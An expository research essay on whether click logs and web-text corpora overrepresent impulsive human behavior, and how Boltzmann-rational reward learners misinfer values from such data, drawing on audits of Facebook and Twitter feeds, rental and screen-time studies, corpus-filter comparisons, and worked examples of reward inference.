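The comparison between the two algorithms has other weaknesses. Users rated how familiar they were with suggested friends, not how much they would like to add them. This probably matters little in the American data, because suggestions from the user's own race and from other races had almost the same average position even before adjusting for familiarity. A more serious problem is that the algorithms do different jobs and presumably use different information, such as the number of mutual friends. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the audit cannot separate deliberation from other possible reasons for the difference in bias.

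The researchers also report what share of posts came from people of the user's own race. It was 44.7% among the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% among the first ten in News Feed, and 59.9% among the ten posts users had most recently liked, reacted to or commented on. The last figure is no higher than the share of own-race posts among all the posts from people that the researchers recorded in News Feed, which was 60.1%. It also comes from only 102 users, and the posts they had interacted with need not have been among those they rated.

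How much impulsive behavior a log contains also depends on which actions the platform counts. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults about social media, streaming and shopping sites and found that the care people reported taking varied widely between actions, even on the same site. According to a *New York Times* report they cite, TikTok ranked videos by a weighted combination of predicted likes, comments and viewing time. Letting a video play takes less thought than writing a comment, so a platform could make its training data more or less impulsive by changing the weights, even if its users behaved the same way.

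### Angry tweets

Favoritism toward one's own group is only one effect that automatic behavior can have on a feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined a wider range of effects on Twitter, now called X. Twitter's main timeline ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Users could also choose a timeline that showed the newest tweets from accounts they followed.

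In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from both timelines. Participants read the tweets in shuffled order, without labels showing which timeline each came from. They judged each tweet's tone, reported how it made them feel and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Tweets in the engagement-based timeline were much angrier than those in the newest-first timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Participants valued the engagement-based timeline's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but valued its political tweets less, by 0.18.

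Overall, the engagement-based ranking did slightly better than sorting by time on what users said they valued. It should have done worse if engagement were simply a record of regrettable impulses, so the result gives that view little support. But the improvement was small for a system with so much data about each user. Twitter's internal tests had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent seems to have risen much more clearly than what users said they valued. For political tweets, users' own answers favored sorting by time over the ranking.

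Anger is also an imperfect sign of impulse. Someone might reply to an angry tweet after an hour's thought because they think it is important to answer, and still prefer to see fewer tweets like it. Milli and colleagues measured the ranking's output but did not observe how participants made the choices it learned from. The algorithm also influences their comparison timeline, since people often follow accounts it has shown them.

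### Why the two audits disagree

The Facebook audit suggests that ranking by what users say they want would reduce favoritism toward their own group, but Milli and colleagues found signs that it would increase it. They built a third timeline by taking the roughly twenty tweets each participant had read and selecting the ten that the participant most wanted to see. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained fewer attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

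Milli and colleagues suggest that the kind of group explains the difference. Many people who favor their own race or religion when scrolling might not endorse this on reflection, while people may favor their own political side deliberately. If so, a learner that treated all in-group favoritism as an automatic error would infer people's political preferences incorrectly.

People also judged different things in the two surveys. A user can usually rate a friend's post about a holiday or a new job without considering the friend's race. The side a political tweet takes is often part of its content, so someone who rates the content is also rating the side. People may also be more candid about disliking the other party than about preferring their own race. If so, the survey results would differ partly because one bias is more embarrassing to admit, even if neither is more automatic than the other.

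Some of the disagreement may come from how Milli and colleagues built their timeline. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, about half of them selected based on engagement. Participants might have welcomed polite tweets from their political opponents if there had been more of them. When asked whether they wanted similar tweets, participants could also answer only yes, no or indifferent. This produced many ties, which the researchers broke at random. When they instead broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the timeline contained much less hostility toward the other side and did not show readers more tweets from their own side. The apparent political favoritism in stated preferences therefore depends partly on how a designer turns coarse answers into a ranking.

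### A minute of scrolling and ten coins

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) used a task that made quick behavior and slower judgment easier to compare. The participants were Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Each had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and was told to respond instinctively. They then saw eight different posts from the same kinds of source and, without the one-minute limit, divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

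Participants interacted about as much with low-quality sources as with high-quality ones, but gave significantly more coins to the high-quality ones. Quality meant mainly how reliable independent raters considered the source. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then receiving many similar, unwanted ones.

The study cannot show how common such gaps are. To learn how people explain the gap, the researchers excluded the four people who showed none, and their final sample was only 20. They also defined a gap broadly, as interacting with a low-quality post but giving that kind of content one coin or less. Someone with no preference who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them exactly one coin, so a single click on a low-quality post could count as a gap.

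In follow-up interviews, the 20 participants chose and ordered posts from a set of 15 to make an ideal feed. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement ranking about two thirds of a standard deviation less than randomly ordered feeds did. If engagement were merely a noisy sign of what the participants thought worth seeing, their feeds should have overlapped with the ranking more than random ones did.

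But participants made these feeds for one of three fictional people, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Kim and colleagues chose this design so that participants would feel less pressure to present themselves well. The feeds therefore reflect participants' views about what someone else ought to see, and people often recommend worthier reading to others than they enjoy themselves. Four participants ended up with feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two had reasoned, as a company would, about how to keep users on the site. The other two had wanted an educational feed but didn't know which sources to trust.

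### When both answers are hasty

A gap between clicks and survey answers does not by itself show that the clicks were impulsive and the answers reflective. Milli and colleagues' participants answered a series of questions about each of roughly twenty tweets. Many of Agan and colleagues' American users went through 60 News Feed items and then 60 friend suggestions. Someone rating the fortieth post may give it less thought than they gave the last comment they wrote. Milli and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, but they say they cannot rule out survey fatigue.

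Survey answers could also differ from clicks because people want to impress the researcher, even when the clicks reflect what they value. Someone who enjoys celebrity gossip, and would still endorse it after a week of thought, might tell a researcher that they want less of it. A learner that trusted the answer over the clicks would then treat a considered preference as an impulse. Asking the same people again after they had time to think would help, but it would not remove their wish to impress. Another approach is to compare two choices that the same person makes at different times, without using survey answers.

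### Films that wait on the shelf

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) uses rental records from Quickflix, an Australian company that mailed DVDs to customers. Customers kept an ordered list of films and could hold three at a time for as long as they liked, with no late fees. They chose what to rent days ahead but decided what to watch on the night. If temptation is stronger for immediate choices, a customer might rent a serious documentary before an action film but watch the action film first.

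To test this, the researchers used ratings in which 145 American volunteers had judged films as things they "should" watch, for their long-term benefits, and things they "want" to watch, for immediate pleasure. Five hundred of the rated films were in the Quickflix catalog. The researchers estimated scores for the rest of the catalog from features such as genre and age. These features explained only 44% of the variation in the volunteers' ratings, so the estimated scores are rough.

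The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006. The same customer kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation toward the "should" end of the scale. Milkman and colleagues calculate that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Across 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other, customers returned the second film before the first 13.3% of the time when they had rented the worthier film first, and 11.3% of the time when they had rented it second.

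That difference amounts to about 120 extra reversals among the 6,019 pairs in which the worthier film came first. After controlling for film length and differences between customers, the researchers estimated the effect at 1.3 points. They consider this conservative, because in some pairs customers may have watched the first film before the second arrived. Still, most reversals must have had other causes, and most customers returned most pairs in the order they had rented them.

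These results could also arise because people like having a documentary available for the rare evening when they are in the mood for one. Milkman and colleagues argue against this explanation because customers with more rental experience showed less of a delay, as they would if they were learning to overcome procrastination. The researchers also surveyed 121 people who had returned such films out of order. Of these, 64.5% said that the tempting film was more appealing at the moment of choice, and 31.4% said that they were saving the worthier one for the right mood. Only 4.1% said they had kept the worthier film because they liked it so much more.

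These records show a conflict between two real choices, which is stronger evidence than a conflict between a click and an answer. The list and the returns are both behavioral logs, but a learner would infer somewhat more interest in documentaries from the list than from the returns. Logs of advance choices, such as saved articles or watchlist items, may therefore record less impulsive choices than logs of what people open on the spot. But a choice made in advance isn't always the more reflective one. Adding a documentary to a list takes little effort, and people may do it out of a vague sense of duty or an idea of who they would like to be.

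### The minutes people would cut

The film study can detect inconsistency but doesn't estimate how much of what people do is impulsive. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to estimate this for social media. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their Android phones.

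A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not immediately override a limit once they reached it. This let participants decide how much time they would have in advance, away from the temptation. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them through the final weeks. Their use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the feature, which suggests that they wanted the limits and weren't just trying to sound disciplined.

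A separate treatment tested whether social media use is habit forming. The researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after they stopped and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, apparently because using the apps less had made it easier to keep using them less.

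The time limits show only part of the effect of self-control problems, because someone who scrolls for longer than they planned tonight also strengthens a habit that will make them scroll more tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues used both results to fit an economic model and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less in the long run, a 31% reduction.

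The 22 minutes was measured directly, but the 48 minutes comes from a model that assumes, among other things, that a habit fades by a constant proportion in each period. The model also assumes that the time limits removed self-control problems completely, which is cautious because any remaining problems would make the true figure higher. On the other hand, the surveys had guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

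Individuals also differed widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes a day for 13%. About 42% had said at the start that they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The researchers caution that the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before the boom in short videos, and that the participants did not represent American adults as a whole. Adjusting the sample to match the population's demographics raised the estimate.

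These figures allow a rough comparison with ordinary life. In the study of everyday temptations by Hofmann and colleagues, about 15% of the desires people acted on were ones they had first tried to resist. The direct measurement for social media is about the same, at 16%, while the model's estimate is twice as high, at 31%. But the temptation study counted desires and the social media study counted minutes, and wishing in advance to use an app less is different from struggling against a desire in the moment. The comparison makes overrepresentation plausible but doesn't establish it, and the answer could easily differ between activities such as watching videos and buying groceries.

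The case that heavy users skew the pooled data is stronger. If the individual estimates average 48 unwanted minutes a day, the 13% of participants with more than 100 account for over a quarter of the unwanted time, while the 22% with fewer than 10 account for less than 5%. A recommender that weighted every logged minute equally would learn disproportionately from the people whose behavior least reflects what they would choose in advance.

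## Does web text overrepresent impulsive behavior?

A log entry records one act, but people also describe and judge acts in writing. Language models learn from huge collections of writing called corpora, which developers gather mostly from the web. How much impulsive behavior a corpus contains depends partly on who writes, what they write about, and which pages the developers keep.

### Insults, stories and apologies

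Web text can contain impulsive acts themselves, as when someone posts an insult without thinking during an online argument about parking. It can also contain descriptions of such acts, as when a neighbor recounts the argument on a local forum or a novelist invents a similar one. Finally, it can contain judgments about them, as when the person who posted the insult writes the next morning that they should have waited, or an advice columnist tells readers to wait a day before replying.

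Judgments about behavior can correct conclusions drawn from acts and reports. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 insults about parking and 200 messages from people who regret sending one. The insults are evidence of what people do when angry, and the regrets are evidence of what they think about it afterward. A learner that kept the two apart could infer that people often insult each other and often wish they hadn't, whereas one that only counted messages would infer that people favor insults.

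Judgments have biases too. Someone who is satisfied with a sharp reply has little reason to write about it later, so judgments probably exaggerate how often people feel regret. Some apologies are insincere. People who condemn a stranger's joke may be acting as hastily as the stranger did, so a comment can be both a judgment of impulsive behavior and an example of it. Because an insult and the apology for it often appear on different sites under different names, judgments are more useful for learning about people in general than about the person who sent a particular insult.

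### A loud minority

According to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online. If so, those users produce, on average, about 81 times as much of it per person as everyone else. A corpus that included all this content would represent people in proportion to how much they post.

In a 2024 paper, the psychologists Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel compare social media to a funhouse mirror because it enlarges the loudest and most extreme voices. In the newspaper article *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?*, Van Bavel notes that people online seem as furious about a television finale as about anything else. Knowt's *Funhouse Mirror Factory*, a set of study notes on the paper, lists its figure that 3% of active accounts are toxic and produce 33% of all content. The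 average toxic account would then post about 16 times as much as the average other account. The 33% covers everything these accounts post, much of it presumably harmless, so it doesn't mean that a third of all content is toxic.

The notes also state that 74% of online conflicts start in 1% of communities. This figure matches a result in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018), which covers one kind of conflict on one site, Reddit. Kumar and colleagues looked for posts in one Reddit community that linked to a discussion in another. They checked whether each link brought in more commenters from the first community than expected, and used a classifier to decide whether the linking post was hostile. Of 137,113 links, 22,075 brought in more commenters than expected, and 1,809 of those came from hostile posts. Less than 1% of communities started 74%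 of these 1,809 conflicts.

That is a small number for 40 months in which Reddit users wrote 1.8 billion comments, though the method would miss any quarrel that stayed within one community. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018), which used a different method, found that 77.2% of conflicts between communities ran in both directions and that most were minor. Larger communities were involved in more conflicts because they had more users.

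It is also unclear whether the people who start these conflicts are acting on impulse. Kumar and colleagues found that very active members of a community tended to start them, while much less active members followed the link and joined in. A regular who writes a post to rally others may have thought about it for some time. Someone who sees the post, clicks and leaves an angry comment is more likely to be acting on impulse, but the researchers could not ask them. University of Bath researchers found that a wave of discussion on X about mass deportations from the UK originated with a handful of fringe far-right accounts in November 2024. If those accounts were campaigning, the resulting text would give a misleading picture of public opinion without being impulsive.

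The same doubt applies to extreme opinions. Van Bavel (2026) argues in *Inside the Funhouse Mirror* that political expression on social media is far more extreme than what most people privately believe. A learner that treated the posts as a sample of the public's values would get those values wrong, whether people wrote them in anger or after careful thought.

### Posts people take back

Deleted posts seem like a natural place to look for regretted impulses. Bhattacharya, Ghosh and Ganguly (2022), in *Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter*, followed more than 200,000 users for four weeks in August 2015 and reported that users deleted about 11% of tweets. The researchers tried to remove automated tweets, malicious accounts and superficial deletions. Annotators then read 100 deleted tweets and 100 kept ones, looking for direct attacks, criticism and other common types of regrettable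 remark. They agreed that 16 of the deleted tweets looked regrettable, compared with 6 of the kept ones.

Regrettable tweets therefore made up a larger share of deleted tweets than of kept ones, but users deleted far fewer tweets than they kept. Out of 1,000 tweets, these rates imply about 18 regrettable ones among the 110 that users delete and about 53 among the 890 they keep. This estimate is rough, because the samples are small and the 11% deletion rate doesn't quite fit a cleaned data set. But it suggests that most tweets a stranger would expect someone to regret stay online, where a corpus builder can collect them.

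Deletion is also a poor sign of impulse. The annotators saw nothing regrettable in 84 of the 100 deleted tweets. An earlier study, *Tweets are forever* (2013), examined 1.6 million deletions and found that deleted and kept tweets differed in some respects but not substantially in others. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that many of those deletions corrected typos or wording. In their own data, deleted tweets contained more swearing than kept ones but also showed signs of careful construction, so people evidently delete some messages they have written with care.

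Haste plays a larger part when people describe their own mistakes. In a YouGov survey covered by Social Media Today, the most common circumstance behind regretted messages was being busy and responding too quickly. People also often regretted messages written late at night or after drinking. But Facebook users in another study regretted some posts because the wrong audience had seen them. An employee who writes a considered complaint about work and regrets it when their manager reads it may still feel the same way about the job.

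A randomized experiment on Twitter comes closer to measuring hasty posting. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes the experiment, which ran for six weeks in 2021 and included 219,052 users who had each written at least one English reply that Twitter's software classed as offensive. When users in one half tried to send such a reply, a prompt asked whether they wanted to review it first. They could send, edit or delete it. The other half saw no prompt.

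Users sent 69% of the flagged replies as written, revised 22% and canceled 9%. Of 100 revisions the researchers examined, 37 made the reply less offensive, 60 left it about as offensive as before and 3 made it worse. Where the offensiveness didn't change, the user had often changed nothing of substance or only put asterisks in a swear word. Users withdrew or softened about 17% of the flagged replies when they had a chance to pause.

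The other 83% were not necessarily carefully considered, since someone in a rage may still be in a rage a few seconds later. But some of those who canceled may have been worried about a penalty from Twitter. Katsaros and colleagues also expected users who saw the prompt to delete fewer tweets later, because they would post fewer things they regretted, but both groups deleted about 18 tweets each. Offensive replies made up only about 3% of all the replies that the comparison group sent, even though the researchers had selected people who wrote at least one.

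Some impulsive writing never reaches a web corpus. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a study of 3.9 million Facebook users in which about 71% censored themselves. If they mostly held back hasty remarks, what they posted was more considered than what they felt like writing. A crawler, the software that collects pages for a corpus, also misses posts that people delete before it arrives.

### More murders than hugs

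Text can also misrepresent what people do, because writers leave out most of it. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme use "reporting bias" to mean the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time".

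Gordon and Van Durme offer two main explanations. People leave out what their readers can take for granted, so they rarely mention that they breathed this morning. People also write about what they care about, even when it isn't surprising. For example, a report on a forest fire will mention every house that burned but probably won't mention the chipmunks.

This bias can make impulsive behavior look either more or less common than it is. People are more likely to write about an impulse that ends in an arrest or a divorce than about an impulse to hug a friend. Web text might therefore exaggerate harmful impulses and nearly omit pleasant ones, which would make it a poor basis for deciding how far to trust impulses in general. But some dramatic acts, such as planned murders, aren't impulsive, and writers also overreport success. In the same data, "won the race" was more than six times as common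 as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Winning a race usually takes months of training, so text can overrepresent self-control too. Similarly, a smoker might write about the day they quit but not about the several thousand mornings when they smoked.

A learner can sometimes work out what is normal from the way people describe exceptions. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "I hadn't slept in days", which implies that people normally sleep at least once a day. Similarly, "for once I waited before answering" implies that the writer usually answers at once. But Gordon and Van Durme note that there is no complete solution, and a learner that only counts events will keep the bias however much text it reads.

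### The same people offline

Much of this evidence concerns hostility. In eight studies with 8,434 participants, Bor and Petersen (2021) found that people who were hostile in political discussions online were just as hostile offline. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* therefore offers little support for the idea that the internet brings out hostile impulses that people would control face to face. The hostile people tended to be driven by a desire for status and drawn to politics, and their behavior was more visible online. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) later extended the research beyond Western countries. According to PsyPost's *Social media users tend to face more political hostility*, people encountered more hostility in less democratic and more unequal countries, so the society people live in seems to matter as well as the medium.

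If people are hostile to gain status, they may have thought about it and may stand by it. A value learner that discounted every hostile post as a lapse would then be too generous to some posters. But Bor and Petersen's results don't imply that web text is a fair sample of human behavior. Text can overrepresent hostility even if nobody behaves any worse online, because a crawler can collect a cruel post years later, while a cruel remark in a bar is gone once people have heard it.

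Most of these studies also concern social media, but models are trained on encyclopedias, books, scientific papers and a good deal of moral argument as well. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) extracted moral judgments from models without using human labels, which would be hard to explain if the training data contained only quarrels.

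### What the filters keep

The people who build a corpus also affect how much impulsive text it contains. In 2019, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 on WebText, a corpus of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. Voting on a post takes a second, so quick reactions helped determine which pages were included. But WebText contained the linked pages, such as news articles and blogs, not the Reddit comments about them.

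Developers now usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and use trained classifiers to pick the pages they want. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, compared two of these quality filters on the same corpus of 200 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages by their educational value. The DCLM filter looks for text that resembles a reference collection consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. This table gives the share of the corpus, in percent, that some of the topics made up before and after each filter:

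| Topic | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Social life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Games | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.7 |

The DCLM filter also kept by far the most comment sections and creative writing. Two developers who start with the same crawl could therefore end up with very different proportions of argument, fiction and instruction.

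A filter that removes hasty writing may also remove what people later wrote about it. The social life category includes subjects such as first dates, so it probably contains embarrassing confessions, regrets and advice. FineWeb-Edu cut the category's share by almost three quarters. Wettig and colleagues don't report how many of the removed pages contained judgments rather than outbursts, but a filter for educational value isn't designed to keep apologies.

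"Quality" in this context has little to do with how carefully someone thought. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for training, which is a proxy for how well the resulting model will do on benchmarks. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters left in most of the sentences that other tools had flagged as harmful.

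Some filters select text by its style. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a paper on how corpora represent African American Language, describes 16 filters, several of which favor text that resembles Wikipedia or another approved source. Such a filter could reject a thoughtful post in an informal dialect and accept a rash opinion in formal prose. Before using its scores to separate considered text from impulsive text, researchers would need to check how well the scores match that distinction.

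Some developers publish enough to show what a finished corpus contains. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the main training mix for OLMo 2, a family of language models. Its web pages are those a classifier ranked in the top 10% of a large collection, and the developers added academic papers, Wikipedia, mathematics and computer code. For OLMo 2's successor, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pool of 8 trillion tokens of web text, which the developers sorted into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. They then filtered the resulting 480 groups and changed the balance of topics. They could also filter and rebalance impulsive and considered writing if they had a classifier that distinguished the two. The companies behind the most popular chatbots disclose much less about their data, so outsiders can't tell whether their corpora have a similar balance.

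### The missing measurement

No researcher appears to have measured how much of a training corpus people wrote on impulse. Psychologists can measure impulsiveness in people, for example by delay discounting, the rate at which a reward loses value to someone as the wait for it grows. *$1 Today or $2 Tomorrow?* (2017) predicted people's delay discounting from their Facebook likes. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites studies that gave language models delay-discounting questions, in which the models' answers changed with the wording. Neither kind of study measures how impulsive the text in a corpus is.

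To find out, researchers could randomly sample recent posts and ask the people who wrote them how long they had thought before writing and whether they still agreed with what they wrote. This would be difficult for old or anonymous pages, and people may not remember how long they thought. The researchers would also need to count impulsive writing separately from writing about impulses. For example, a novel full of a gambler's reckless behavior may have taken ten years to write.

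Until someone does this, the case for overrepresentation is strongest when unfiltered social media is compared with the population, because a few prolific people write most of the political content and hostile behavior is more visible online than offline. Even there, the evidence is better for hostility and extremity than for impulse. Compared with daily life, web text seems to contain too many dramatic events and too few ordinary ones, whether or not anyone acted on impulse. If impulsive behavior is defined most broadly, as anything done without thinking, a filtered corpus may well underrepresent it. Habit triggered 65% of the everyday behaviors that Rebar and colleagues recorded, and people probably write a much smaller share of encyclopedia entries and physics papers without thinking.

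## What does a standard value learner conclude from impulsive data?

How badly impulsive data mislead a learner depends partly on the rule it uses to infer values from choices. The usual rule is Boltzmann rationality, under which people's mistakes are random and serious ones are rare. With two options and β fixed at 1, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which developers still use to train reward models, as in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026).

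### Nine cigarettes out of ten

Imagine a smoker who has ten chances to smoke, takes nine of them and abstains once. (The example is invented.) Let Δ be the value of smoking minus the value of abstaining. The Boltzmann rule links Δ to the odds of smoking:

$$\frac{P(\text{smoke})}{P(\text{abstain})} = e^{\beta\Delta}$$

The observed odds are 9 to 1. With β = 1, the best-fitting Δ is ln 9, or about 2.2. The learner infers that smoking is better for this person by 2.2 units, where a difference of one unit would lead someone to pick the better option about 73% of the time.

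The learner counts every failed attempt to quit as further evidence that the person likes smoking, so relapses raise its estimate. If the smoker tries to quit, fails, and ends up smoking on 19 occasions out of 20, Δ rises to ln 19, or about 2.9. At 99 out of 100, it is about 4.6. A Bayesian learner with a neutral prior would give lower estimates, but they would still be positive and rise with each cigarette.

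Changing β doesn't fix this, because the data determine only the product βΔ. Halving β doubles the estimate of Δ, and no positive β makes it negative. But β affects how confident the learner is. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that smoking is better by one unit or that abstaining is, and starts with even odds. After nine cigarettes and one abstention, the odds in favor of smoking are e^(8β) to 1, which is about 3,000 to 1 if β is 1 but only 2.2 to 1 if β is 0.1.

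The 3,000 to 1 figure also depends on treating the ten choices as independent evidence. If one persistent craving led to all nine cigarettes, they are closer to a single piece of evidence recorded nine times.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of the point about confidence. When a person chooses poorly, the probability the learner's model gives that choice under the person's true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. They note that much earlier work left β at 1, and recommend guessing β too low rather than too high.

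They also tested the default on simulated people who moved around a grid of colored squares with different rewards. Some were myopic, meaning they gave too little weight to later rewards. The learner did better with them if it first estimated β from their behavior on tasks with known rewards. But this didn't help with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about their chances. Even with a fitted β, the learner often did much worse than one given an exact description of the person's bias.

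*Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a myopic person who looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward, unaware of a larger one farther away. The standard learner assumes that the person considered both, so it infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality made the learner's inferences far worse than the biases did when the learner knew about them.

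Delay can mislead a learner in the same way as relapse. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, simulated a learner that observes Alice putting off a tedious task, such as writing a paper, until the last of nine days. The learner assumes that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. Since an optimal agent would do the task on the first day or never, after six days the learner is very confident, wrongly, that Alice doesn't care enough about the task to do it. When she finishes it on the ninth day, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it began.

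A learner can also mistake self-control for pleasure, as well as impulse for preference. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behavior correctly 99% of the time.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of the person can produce a large error in the inferred rewards. Under some further assumptions, though, the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model, and in experiments the inferred rewards became steadily more accurate as the model did. These last two results are encouraging for learners that model human biases explicitly.

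### Ten people who click a lot

The smoker's data came from one person, but most systems pool data from many. Suppose an invented video platform has 100 users. Ten heavy users make 100 clicks each, and 80% of their clicks go to junk. Ninety light users make 10 clicks each, and 30% go to junk. The log then contains 1,900 clicks, of which 800 + 270 = 1,070 are on junk, or 56%. The average person's junk share is much lower:

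$$\frac{10 \times 80\% + 90 \times 30\%}{100} = 35\%$$

Suppose also that each user would, on reflection, endorse spending 15% of their clicks on junk. A learner that took the log at face value would be off by 41 percentage points. About 21 of those points come from the heavy users' extra clicks, and the other 20 from treating every click as endorsed. The platform could remove the 21 points by weighting each click from a heavy user a tenth as much as one from a light user. Reweighting can't remove the other 20, because the 15% can't be inferred from the log.

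Reweighting still matters a great deal because it corrects the learner's ranking of junk and better videos. If each click is a choice between the two, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 puts junk ahead by 0.25 units in the raw log. After reweighting, junk is behind by 0.62 units, though the endorsed share of 15% would put it behind by 1.73.

Ordinary training lets the extra clicks count because it adds up one term for each choice, not one for each person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes a single reward model fitted to many people's comparisons as the utility function of a "mythical" user. On the invented platform, this user clicks on junk 56% of the time, although none of the hundred users clicks on it at that rate. Recommender systems that learn a separate profile for each user still share information between users, and *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation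 with Unbalanced Interactions* (2022) explains that active users tend to have more influence on what such a system learns about each item.

If the platform instead learned about each user separately, pooling would cause no error. But the platform would still infer that heavy users want 80% junk, which is 65 points too high, and that light users want 30%, which is 15 points too high. The largest errors would then affect the ten people who already watch the most junk.

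Real data can be just as uneven as the invented platform's, where the more active half of users makes 74% of the clicks. Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, examined three standard datasets of location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews. The more active half of users in these datasets supplied 75% to 80% of the interactions.

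Liu and colleagues' results are also a reason not to discount heavy users automatically. They trained a recommender on a random group of users, then added people of different types and measured how much its suggestions for the original group improved. In all three datasets, very active users with unusual tastes helped most overall, so Liu and colleagues propose giving such users extra weight. These users also had the most interactions per person, so some of their advantage may have come from the amount of data. The study measured how well the recommender predicted interactions it hadn't seen, not what people endorse. Still, someone who has reviewed 200 books is not necessarily impulsive, and a platform that cut their weight might underweight a careful judge of books.

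Giving everyone equal weight also doesn't guarantee the best result for the average person. Suppose three quarters of users prefer answer A to answer B by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rest prefer B by 1. B is better on average, but if each user compares the answers once and β is 5, A wins 55% of the comparisons, so a reward model scores it higher. This happens because comparisons convey little about how strongly people prefer an answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user makes only one comparison, no method can avoid this problem for every population. At β = 5, some populations would get at most about 40% of the best achievable average utility.

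### A session that lasts too long

Both invented examples treat the link between impulse and value as given. The scrolling model that Kleinberg and colleagues built derives it from how a session unfolds. A user consumes items one at a time, and four quantities determine how long they stay and how much they gain:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, the user's slower and more deliberate side, while it is still interested.
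- W is the value of what the user would otherwise do with the time an item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, the impulsive side, and carries the user on to the next item without a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", as with a bowl of potato chips that is hard to stop eating.

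A session begins with items that system 2 wants. Let L be the expected number of these. The user consumes one item and then, with probability q, is back in the same position, so L = 1 + qL, which gives L = 1/(1−q). Each of these items brings an average net gain of v − W.

Once system 2 has had enough, the user would like to leave, but can't do so while items keep appealing to system 1. Let M be the expected number of unwanted items. With probability p there is one more, after which the user faces the same risk again. So M = p(1 + M), which gives M = p/(1−p). Each unwanted item costs W and brings system 2 nothing. Adding the two parts of the session gives:

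$$\text{expected session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{expected utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

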